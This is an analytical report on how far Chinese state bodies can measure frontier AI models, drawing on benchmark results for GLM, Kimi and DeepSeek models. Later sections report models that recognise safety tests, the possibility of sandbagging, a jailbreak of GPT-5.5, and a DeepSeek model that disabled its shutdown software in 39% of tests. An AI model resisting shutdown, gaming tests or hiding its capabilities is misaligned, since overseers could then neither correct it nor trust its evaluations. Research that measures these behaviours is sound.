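Much of the security services' and the PLA's work is secret, so the evidence comes in three grades. Some claims are documented in public records, such as a military tender or a minister's article. Others come from named analysts, who rely on private conversations or piece together scattered records. The rest are conjecture about what such organisations would probably do. Many documents show the PLA buying language models, but there is much less evidence that anyone in the security system measures and compares them.

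### The MSS and its research fronts

Sheehan makes the most direct claim about the MSS, writing that it is "involved in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities". He says this in one clause of a list of agencies and doesn't name a model, a method or a result. He could mean that MSS staff measure how well AI models find software flaws, or that they look for flaws in AI products, which is ordinary security work and wouldn't tell them how capable a model is. Sheehan knows Chinese AI policy well, but he warns that parts of his survey are informed speculation, so the claim is an analyst's report rather than documentary evidence.

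If the MSS tests models, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC) would be a natural place to do it. *BIETA* (Thorne 2025), an investigation for the security company Recorded Future, describes CNITSEC as almost certainly a public face of the MSS's former 13th Bureau, which specialised partly in protecting networks and breaking into them. CNITSEC certifies security companies and runs one of China's national vulnerability databases. Z.ai plans to tell state databases about the flaws that GLM-5.3 finds, so the MSS may learn something about the model from these reports, but this is conjecture.

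Thorne traces a second organisation, the Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA), to the MSS, mostly through the careers of people linked to it. Public profiles list Wu Shizhong as a BIETA researcher. He ran CNITSEC from 2005 to 2013 and headed the MSS's science and technology bureau in 2009. You Xingang led BIETA from 2008 to 2023, and a 2012 source calls him a deputy director of CNITSEC. BIETA's address is beside or inside what is almost certainly the MSS headquarters compound. Thorne concludes that BIETA is likely a front for the ministry's First Research Institute.

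BIETA's website lists laboratories for testing integrated circuits, network technology and multimedia. Of 87 academic papers that its staff wrote or co-wrote between 1991 and 2023, at least 40 deal with steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files. Its researchers have also worked on detecting forged images and video, and in 2016 they co-wrote a paper on using a neural network to read Uyghur text. A BIETA subsidiary, CIII, offers penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's websites, servers or cloud systems to find weak points.

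Most of this work checks a product against a known requirement or looks for a familiar type of weakness. Testers of a frontier model have to find out what it can do, because it doesn't come with a complete list of its capabilities. Thorne's count of papers stops in 2023, though, and BIETA may have expanded its AI work since then.

In September 2026, MSS minister Chen Yixin warned about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The warning shows that the ministry is paying attention to these models, but not that it can test them. Chen listed six major risks from AI, beginning with threats to political security, and presented the two models as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen wrote only that some countries and organisations could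 now find flaws quickly and link the steps of an attack automatically.

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the article also had a diplomatic purpose. He says in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing was entering talks with Washington with a view of AI safety shaped by rivalry. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen also used the article to ask for an AI security supervision platform, which would monitor risks and give early warnings, and for closer coordination between government departments. If the MSS already had a good system for measuring frontier models, its minister would have less reason to ask for such a platform. But he may have meant something broader that several departments could share, and an intelligence chief wouldn't necessarily mention what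 his own staff can do.

The ministry had also warned developers in June about relay services, which resell access to foreign models such as Claude. According to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors*, some operators could substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer paid for. Catching this means comparing the answers with those of the genuine model, which takes a little of the skill an evaluator needs. But the ministry didn't report any tests, and a few customer complaints would have been enough to prompt the warning.

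### The police ministry

The MPS has a documented role in writing AI security standards, including the one behind the CAC's filing procedure. Its Third Research Institute, in Shanghai, is best known for testing security products such as firewalls. Neither task requires knowing how to measure a language model's abilities, so the idea that the institute evaluates frontier models is conjecture.

The institute could take on such work. According to NDTV, Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside bodies testing open models. Asia Society says the police ministry is paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems and to the security risks of using them.

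The police may also be able to reach unreleased models through the graded protection system, which sets stricter security rules for more important networks. The ministry's Cybersecurity Protection Bureau enforces these rules, and inspections under them could cover the computers where a developer keeps such models. But inspectors would mainly check whether a model could be stolen rather than test capabilities such as designing an experiment.

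### What the PLA looks for and buys

The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission looks for commercial technology useful to the military through local teams called National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Rapid Response Groups. Asia Society names Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen among the cities where they are visibly active. The groups appear from open records to have kept working through recent purges, although Liu Guozhi, who led the commission from 2016 to 2021, lost his place on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' roster in March 2026.

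Asia Society believes these groups give the PLA a direct way to track frontier AI and pass assessments upward. They might well hear about an impressive model early. But a scout mainly needs to know whether a product would help a particular unit, and could judge that from the company's own demonstration. Of the leading developers, only Tencent has its headquarters in one of the three cities. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, and Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance are in Beijing, where the groups may also be active without leaving much of a public record.

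The PLA's AI purchasing is better documented. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of tenders from 2023 and 2024 and found requests for decision-support systems, sensor tools and software that combines data from many sources. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe tenders in which the PLA sought to buy systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

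The table combines three of these tenders with two published research results, from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* and The Decoder.

| Who | Model | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science | ChatBIT, adapted from Meta's Llama 13B | Intelligence and operational decisions | About 90% of GPT-4's performance |
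| Xi'an Technological University | A system based on DeepSeek | Analysing combat scenarios | 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds |
| Military unit in Anhui, March 2025 | DeepSeek and other large models | Training network for cyberattack and defence | None: a tender |
| PLA research laboratory, May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | None: a tender |
| PLA unit, August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | None: a tender |

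The work on ChatBIT is the closest military researchers have come to a capability evaluation. The model's 90% score means little unless the tasks are known, and the researchers were scoring their own model. They did learn to adapt a foreign open model to a new purpose, which takes skills similar to those evaluators use when they tune a model to bring out its full ability.

The Xi'an result measures the system's speed but doesn't show whether its analyses were good. Planners would supposedly need 48 hours for the same work, which would make the system 3,600 times faster. The university isn't part of the PLA, and it too was describing its own system.

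PLA tenders aren't a reliable guide to which developer is ahead, either. The Decoder, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reports that several of the army's procurement documents named DeepSeek and only one named Alibaba's Qwen. The buyers may have tested both and preferred DeepSeek, but they also had other reasons to choose it. DeepSeek was famous and free to download, and *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes military discussions in which its success counts as a political as well as a technical achievement.

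### From hacking to judging models

The Anhui tender is the most interesting because the unit wanted a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attack and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". There may be others like it. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure and perhaps for training AI to help. This evidence is weaker than the tender because it relies on journalists' reading of the documents.

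A range like this could become a capability test with fairly small changes. Testers would start each model from the same point on a freshly reset network, give it the same tools and number of steps, and record how far it got. After enough runs, they would have a comparison much like the Shanghai laboratory's.

Experienced hackers would probably build a more realistic network than most AI researchers could, because they know how organisations defend real ones. They would also be better at judging whether an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) works, whether the flaw was already known and how much damage an attacker could do with it.

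But an attacker needs to get in only once, whereas an evaluator also has to count the failures. Suppose one model breaks into the network in two runs out of 20 and another in four. Both would be useful to an attacker. The second succeeded twice as often, but with so few runs the difference could easily be luck, and a tester who didn't know that might report that the second model is better when it isn't.

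Some of the skill of elicitation, or getting a model's best work, carries over from hacking to testing. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, that had used Claude to search for software flaws with little supervision. Martin reports that the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Nothing in Martin's account ties the group to the government, but if students can get these results from a model, the MSS and its contractors probably can too. However, this would teach them how to make a model better at hacking, not how to get its best work in chemistry or mathematics. Retraining a large model to remove its refusals also takes machine-learning engineers and a lot of computing power.

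General ability is harder for the security services and the PLA to judge, because it covers many fields and each needs testers who can tell good work from bad. The ability to automate AI research is harder still to judge. Testers would need to recognize a worthwhile experiment and determine how much a model had contributed to it, and many people with that expertise work for the developers.

Hacking tests could therefore miss a leading developer whose models were speeding up its own research but had ordinary hacking scores. The tests can also be misleading when a developer has deliberately weakened its model's hacking ability before release, as Moonshot did.

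In the United States, the June executive order puts national-security agencies in charge of the classified cyber benchmark but has them coordinate with CAISI. Those agencies include the National Security Agency, which Asia Society credits with significant AI expertise.

### What a hidden programme would leave behind

A serious secret programme would need to test the strongest models from several developers and repeat the work with each new version. Its staff would probably want to run the models on their own computers, which takes a lot of hardware. The PLA laboratory in the table asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which at the usual 80 gigabytes each would hold 1.28 terabytes. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not quite fit on them, even heavily compressed. The laboratory wanted the chips for physics-related modelling with much smaller AI models, but the request shows that a purchase of roughly the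 right size can turn up in public records.

Such a programme would also need staff, who leave traces in job advertisements, papers and patents. Recorded Future (2025) used PLA media, academic papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publications to study how the military uses generative AI in intelligence work. The same sources could reveal a team that compared models. Its reports would also be evidence, but only if someone leaked them. CAISI published 21 pages on a single Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), but the MSS would have strong reasons to keep a similar document secret.

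Developers and officials might also give clues to hidden testing. A company might delay a model without explanation, or officials might mention an ability before the developer had announced it. Hidden testers might also demand cuts like those Moonshot and Tencent made to their models' cyber abilities, but worries about misuse or the proposed export controls could explain those cuts just as well.

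The Anhui tender, the leaked documents and Sheehan's remark make it fairly likely that some part of the security system tries out Chinese models on hacking tasks. None of them concerns general ability or shows anyone comparing several developers' best models.

The lack of better evidence rules out little, because secret work can go unreported for months or years. BIETA had existed since at least 1990, but Thorne found no earlier public reporting on it when he profiled it in 2025. McFaul and Bresnick say their records give only a limited view of the PLA's offensive cyber work. Even in the United States, classified nuclear tests of Anthropic's models began in April 2024, and the Axios report that Asia Society cites for them came out that November.

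A small team that downloads open weights and tests their hacking ability could therefore exist without outsiders knowing. A programme that regularly ranked all the leading developers, counting their closed and unreleased models, would be much harder to hide, because it would need the cooperation of half a dozen companies and the silence of many of their employees. ChinaTalk's "black box" story, in which developers hand over every major update, would require a programme of that size.

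## Measuring a released model without the developer's help

A state can test a model with published weights without the developer's permission. The American government has tested several Chinese models this way and published much of its method, which gives a good idea of what a Chinese institute could learn from such tests and what it would need to run them.

### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, using Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips. It sent no questions to Z.ai's service.

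A capable model can score poorly if it is badly configured. To rule this out, CAISI checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two public tests, one in science and one in mathematics. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, used a prompt Z.ai had published. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI relied on Z.ai's public instructions to get the model to perform at its best, but it didn't need the company's staff or computers.

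The table gives seven of CAISI's nine capability tests, with scores in percent and standard errors after the ± sign.

| Test | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve hacking-competition challenges | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
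| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | Solve science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
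| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

The last two tests are too easy to separate these models. The hacking tests and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has never published, separate them much better.

To put all the models on one scale, CAISI used item response theory, a method psychologists developed to compare students taking exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates the model's chance of success as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. CAISI fitted the overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released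 six months earlier. On a separate scale for hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open model on standard coding tests and described its capability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" for similar amounts of output. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 and 19 points behind Opus 4.8. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the gap was 12 points. It may be smaller there because GLM-5.2 was trained on some of the public problems, though the two tests also involve different kinds of work.

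An official who relied on Z.ai's announcement would therefore have overrated the model, at least for the kind of software work PortBench tests. Z.ai published no scores for hacking, so the official would have learned nothing about that ability.

CAISI could have done more to draw out GLM-5.2's capabilities, since it left the model's trained-in refusals in place. The refusals probably didn't affect the ExploitBench score much, because GLM-5.2 never refused in a separate check on ten of the benchmark's tasks.

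### A quick look at Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, and the two agencies ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

One of these was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The top result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on an average of 20. With partial progress included, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according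 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In the other test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, but the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

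The agencies' estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it rested on ExploitBench alone. UK AISI planned to test the model again after the weights were released, but its blog listed no such follow-up in late November. Irregular, a private company, ran its own copy. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, where GLM-5.2 had solved none. Kimi K3 produced no verified solution in a harder set that involved looking for flaws in real products.

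Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking in all of these tests. Two foreign governments were therefore able to tell, within a week of Kimi K3's release, which of two Beijing companies had the stronger model for hacking. A Chinese institute with similar tests could have done the same.

### Turning scores into months

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

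The shorter end of the new range comes from 70 tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. A technically minded beginner could do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

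The longer end of the range comes from the simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than individual tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly understates the capabilities of open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

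These estimates date quickly and vary between testers. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. CAISI's parent agency put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A model's lag in hacking also isn't a good guide to its lag in other areas. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives a longer lag for DeepSeek's model across all of CAISI's subjects than UK AISI found in its hacking tasks.

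### What the work requires

Testing from weights takes hardware, unpublished tasks, specialists and models for comparison.

The hardware needed depends on the model. Kimi K3 is as big as K3.1 Pro, so it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory even when heavily compressed. A single server with eight B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, so a testing team wouldn't need a large data centre. Getting the chips could be harder in China, because American export controls cover Nvidia's most advanced products. The eight older chips used in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests together had less than half the memory Kimi K3 needs.

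A state institute could also rent computers from a Chinese cloud company. It would have to check that the host was running the model properly, since the same open model can be more accurate on one service than on another. Artificial Analysis (2026) has launched an index to track these differences. Alibaba would be an awkward host because it also develops models.

Unpublished tasks are harder to obtain. The Straits Times reports that Irregular, in separate tests of GLM-5.3, found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. A tester who looked only at the final answers might have mistaken this for skill. Max Fenkell of the American company Scale AI, which sells secret tests, makes the same case for them in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale built 600 chemistry questions with CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, using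 experts to write them and PhD-level evaluators to review them.

CAICT has its own question sets, but it hasn't made clear how many of its capability questions remain secret. The MSS may have a better source of hacking tasks, because the vulnerability database at CNITSEC, its likely public arm, may receive reports of flaws before they become public. Nobody has documented the MSS using such reports to test models.

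Japan's AI Safety Institute's test of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench shows how much specialists matter. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model first scored 0.61 out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly to do with whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

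A less careful team would have wrongly reported that Z.ai's new model was worse than its old one, which would have seriously misled any ministry that relied on the result. Finding the error was cheap, with an estimated usage charge of $679 for running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks. The runs took about 74 hours.

The Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and China's security services have people who could do this work, and domestic models for comparison are easy to get. But no single Chinese body is known to have everything the work requires.

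### How big a lead has to be

Even a well-run test can't pick out a small lead if it has too few tasks. Suppose two models each attempt 41 tasks, as in ExploitBench, and one succeeds on about 50% and the other on about 60%. A different choice of tasks would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how large such chance differences usually are. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on n independent tasks each, the standard error of the gap is

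√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error here is √(0.49/41), or about 11 percentage points. The 10-point gap is smaller than that, so two equally good models could easily produce it.

An evaluator would need roughly 390 independent tasks per model (about (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49/0.10²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That is more than nine times as many tasks as ExploitBench has. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing their results task by task can reduce the number needed, because some of the chance variation then affects both models equally.

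A big lead is much easier to detect. If one model succeeded on 20 of 41 tasks and another on none, the chance that equally good models would produce a gap that large would be less than one in a million. But Kimi K3's zero doesn't prove that it can never reach the top level, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 41.

Repeating the same tasks helps an evaluator less than adding new ones. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic counted 50 complete exploits by GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts on ExploitBench and 56 by Mythos Preview. The benchmark has 41 tasks, so each model presumably attempted each one ten times. Even if every attempt were independent, the 1.5-point gap would be smaller than its standard error of 2.3 points. Repeats improve the estimate of how reliably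 the models exploit these 41 flaws, but they reveal little about how the models would do on others.

The same problem affects comparisons between Chinese developers. On PortBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 2.1 points more than GLM-5.2, with a standard error of about seven points on the difference. CAISI can't tell from this test which of the two is better at this work, although Mythos Preview's lead over both is obvious. A Chinese tester with a few dozen good tasks would probably notice if Moonshot made a jump that large, but would need hundreds of tasks to tell whether Moonshot was slightly ahead of Alibaba.

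### The missing American models

Chinese testers would struggle to get the access that CAISI had for its comparisons. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, turned off. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the public versions keep these safeguards on, and that Mythos Preview went only to members of Project Glasswing.

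Chinese institutes can access some American models. CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory have both included GPT-5.2 in their comparisons. Unofficial access also exists. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from advanced US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on this extraction. These American accusations are against companies and don't show that state testers have the same access.

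Unofficial access would also make measurements unreliable. A reseller might secretly substitute a cheaper model, as the MSS has warned. Even with the real model, filters could block hacking tasks and make it look less capable than it is.

Results also depend heavily on which American models are tested. In a November test by the Israeli firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at finding flaws planted in web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test included none of Anthropic's models. July's comparison with unrestricted models produced very different results, so an official who saw only the November test might think China had caught up in hacking.

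Chinese evaluators may therefore be able to rank domestic developers but only roughly compare them with the world frontier. This is a small handicap if officials want to know which Chinese company is ahead, but a more serious one if they want to know whether that company has reached the level of Mythos.

American experts have suggested joint U.S.-Chinese testing, which could help. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations would become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. These experts would probably consider close inspection of a model's weights and training data unacceptable.

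In the meantime, published scores fill part of the gap. ExploitBench is public, and CAISI ran it using Inspect, the free British software that the Shanghai laboratory has also used. A Chinese institute could start by testing GLM-5.2, whose weights are the same for everyone. If its score came close to CAISI's score for that model, the institute could test a newer Chinese model the same way and compare the result with CAISI's scores for American models. The comparison would be approximate, because official testers' ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 range from 17.5% to 24.4% depending on the set-up. This method wouldn't work for PortBench, which CAISI keeps private.

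Officials could also use independent rankings, though a model can drop in these just because other companies release newer ones. The Korea Times reports that Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis' index in July to ninth by September as American companies released new models. To rank domestic models, officials could ignore the American entries and compare the Chinese scores directly.

Beijing would then rely on foreign testers instead of its own companies, and those testers decide what to publish. The House committee's November report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

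## Unreleased models and results that understate ability

No tester, foreign or Chinese, can measure a model that its developer has kept to itself. How far tests of released models understate a developer's ability depends on how long it holds models back and how fast they are improving. If the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rises about 15 points a year, and a Chinese firm improving at that rate keeps a finished model in-house for six months, anyone who tests only released models will miss about 7 points of progress.

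A six-month lead would be large by recent standards. In Epoch's figures for late 2025, less than one point separated the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The gap with the United States is also about six months, at least on CAISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 matched an American model released six months earlier. A firm secretly six months ahead of GLM-5.2 could therefore have been roughly level with the newest American models while trailing them on every published test.

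Rival firms also hold models back, so the error in a ranking depends on the difference between their delays. If one firm waits six months and its nearest competitor waits two, and both improve at the same rate, the first has a hidden advantage of 5 points. A two-week delay, like the one Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3's weights, hides little more than half a point.

Real progress is less steady than this. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate of the gap in hacking didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A firm that withheld a model just after such a jump could hide far more than 7 points, while a firm that withheld a disappointing model might hide nothing.

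The developer may not know how capable its model is, either. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional stories, Z.ai finds out only through late internal tests. If that happened at a real company, officials could read every test result the company had and still miss its lead.

### Why a test can score too low

Officials who obtain a model can still underrate it, most often because of weak elicitation. Japan's testers at first gave GLM-5.3 a lower hacking score than its predecessor because of their own settings. They found the problem by reading the logs.

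Too little computing time has a similar effect. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking task on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.10)ⁿ

That comes to about 65% for ten attempts and 99% for 44. A tester who can run only one attempt will most likely record a failure, while a developer with idle computers could get the attack to work. But extra attempts don't help if the tester stops each one too early. A model that needs 300 steps will score zero under a 150-step limit however often it tries.

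Testers may also be given a different version from the one released. When UK AISI examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem before launch, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Ability can also change between test and launch. If a Chinese firm showed officials an early version in March and went on training it until May, the March score would understate the released model's ability. There is no documented case of a Chinese developer doing this to mislead a regulator, but it could happen without any intent to deceive.

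### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it treats the task as a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, when they showed that frontier models could distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use.

Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, published figures for Chinese models in June 2026. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes how the lab's founders tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. They used a test originally developed by Anthropic, which puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation.

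Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest in the comparison. Chinese models had scored close to zero a few months earlier.

Neo's researchers attribute DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. V4 Pro's written reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional, but its behavior didn't consistently reflect this. If the researchers are right, scores will rise as Chinese models improve, and the models that officials most need to measure will be the hardest to test.

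It isn't clear exactly what the percentages measure. AI Safety Speaker events' *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, an announcement for a talk by Neo's founder, describes the 60% as the share of test instances in which Kimi showed awareness. The Next Web takes it as the share in which Kimi recognised the test and adjusted its responses. This matters because a model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and still respond as it otherwise would have. It may also recognise a story as fiction without concluding that anyone is assessing it.

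The test is also limited because it measures how a model behaves under pressure, not how well it can program or do chemistry. All three companies have since released newer models.

In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on one of those newer models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise the evaluations, so these figures may not fully reflect normal use.

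A model may do badly on a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They have documented it in some Western models, according to The Next Web. Neither Neo's results nor Fangcun's show a Chinese model doing it. The Indian Express reports that the latest AI Safety Governance Framework lists concealed capabilities among its risks, so Chinese officials are aware of the possibility.

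Evaluators who hold a model's weights can partly counter its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal signals as it ran and moved its behaviour closer to what it would do in ordinary use. An official with only an account on the developer's servers can't try this. Even good access is not always enough for an assessment. The same paper mentions an outside group that declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

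### What the developers publish

Officials and outsiders can rarely check a doubtful result against the developer's own safety tests because few of those tests are public. In SemiAnalysis's October count, 31 of 857 Chinese releases had a published safety result tied to the model, and nine (about 1%) had one at or before launch.

The count depends heavily on its rules, which Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes. The researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General assurances didn't count. DeepSeek, for instance, has a public document describing its safety evaluations and attack tests, but this description isn't a result for a named model.

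The researchers also didn't apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose a company publishes test results for its flagship but not for the eight smaller versions it releases later. It would score one out of nine, or 11%, even if only the flagship could do much harm. SemiAnalysis warned against turning the companies' percentages into a safety ranking.

The count is poor evidence that firms are hiding how good their models are at coding or science, because it leaves out private tests and general capability scores. The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so it is hard to say how unusual the Chinese figure of 3.6% is.

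### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Developers want to look strong mostly for commercial reasons. Tech Policy Press points out that the attention DeepSeek received showed other Chinese start-ups how an open release could help them attract investment and talent. Developers also want customers, and a new model can quickly attract heavy use. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a site where developers compare and use models, in the week after its release.

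The state also rewards AI development. Lawfare describes Beijing's 2026 programme of vouchers for computing power and competition among Chinese cities to offer such rewards. A firm applying for this support presumably wants its models to look as strong as possible, though Lawfare doesn't say that cities base support on test scores.

DeepSeek's report on V4 shows how a firm can make its model look stronger without publishing a false number. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 was competitive with leading American models. CAISI, which had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, found weaker results on some tests that DeepSeek had left out, including a partly private set of reasoning puzzles and CAISI's own unpublished programming test. DeepSeek may have had innocent reasons for its selection, but an official who saw only its report would have overestimated the model.

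Companies don't always overstate their models' abilities. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 was not at the frontier, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. However, anyone could soon test K3 and disprove an exaggerated claim.

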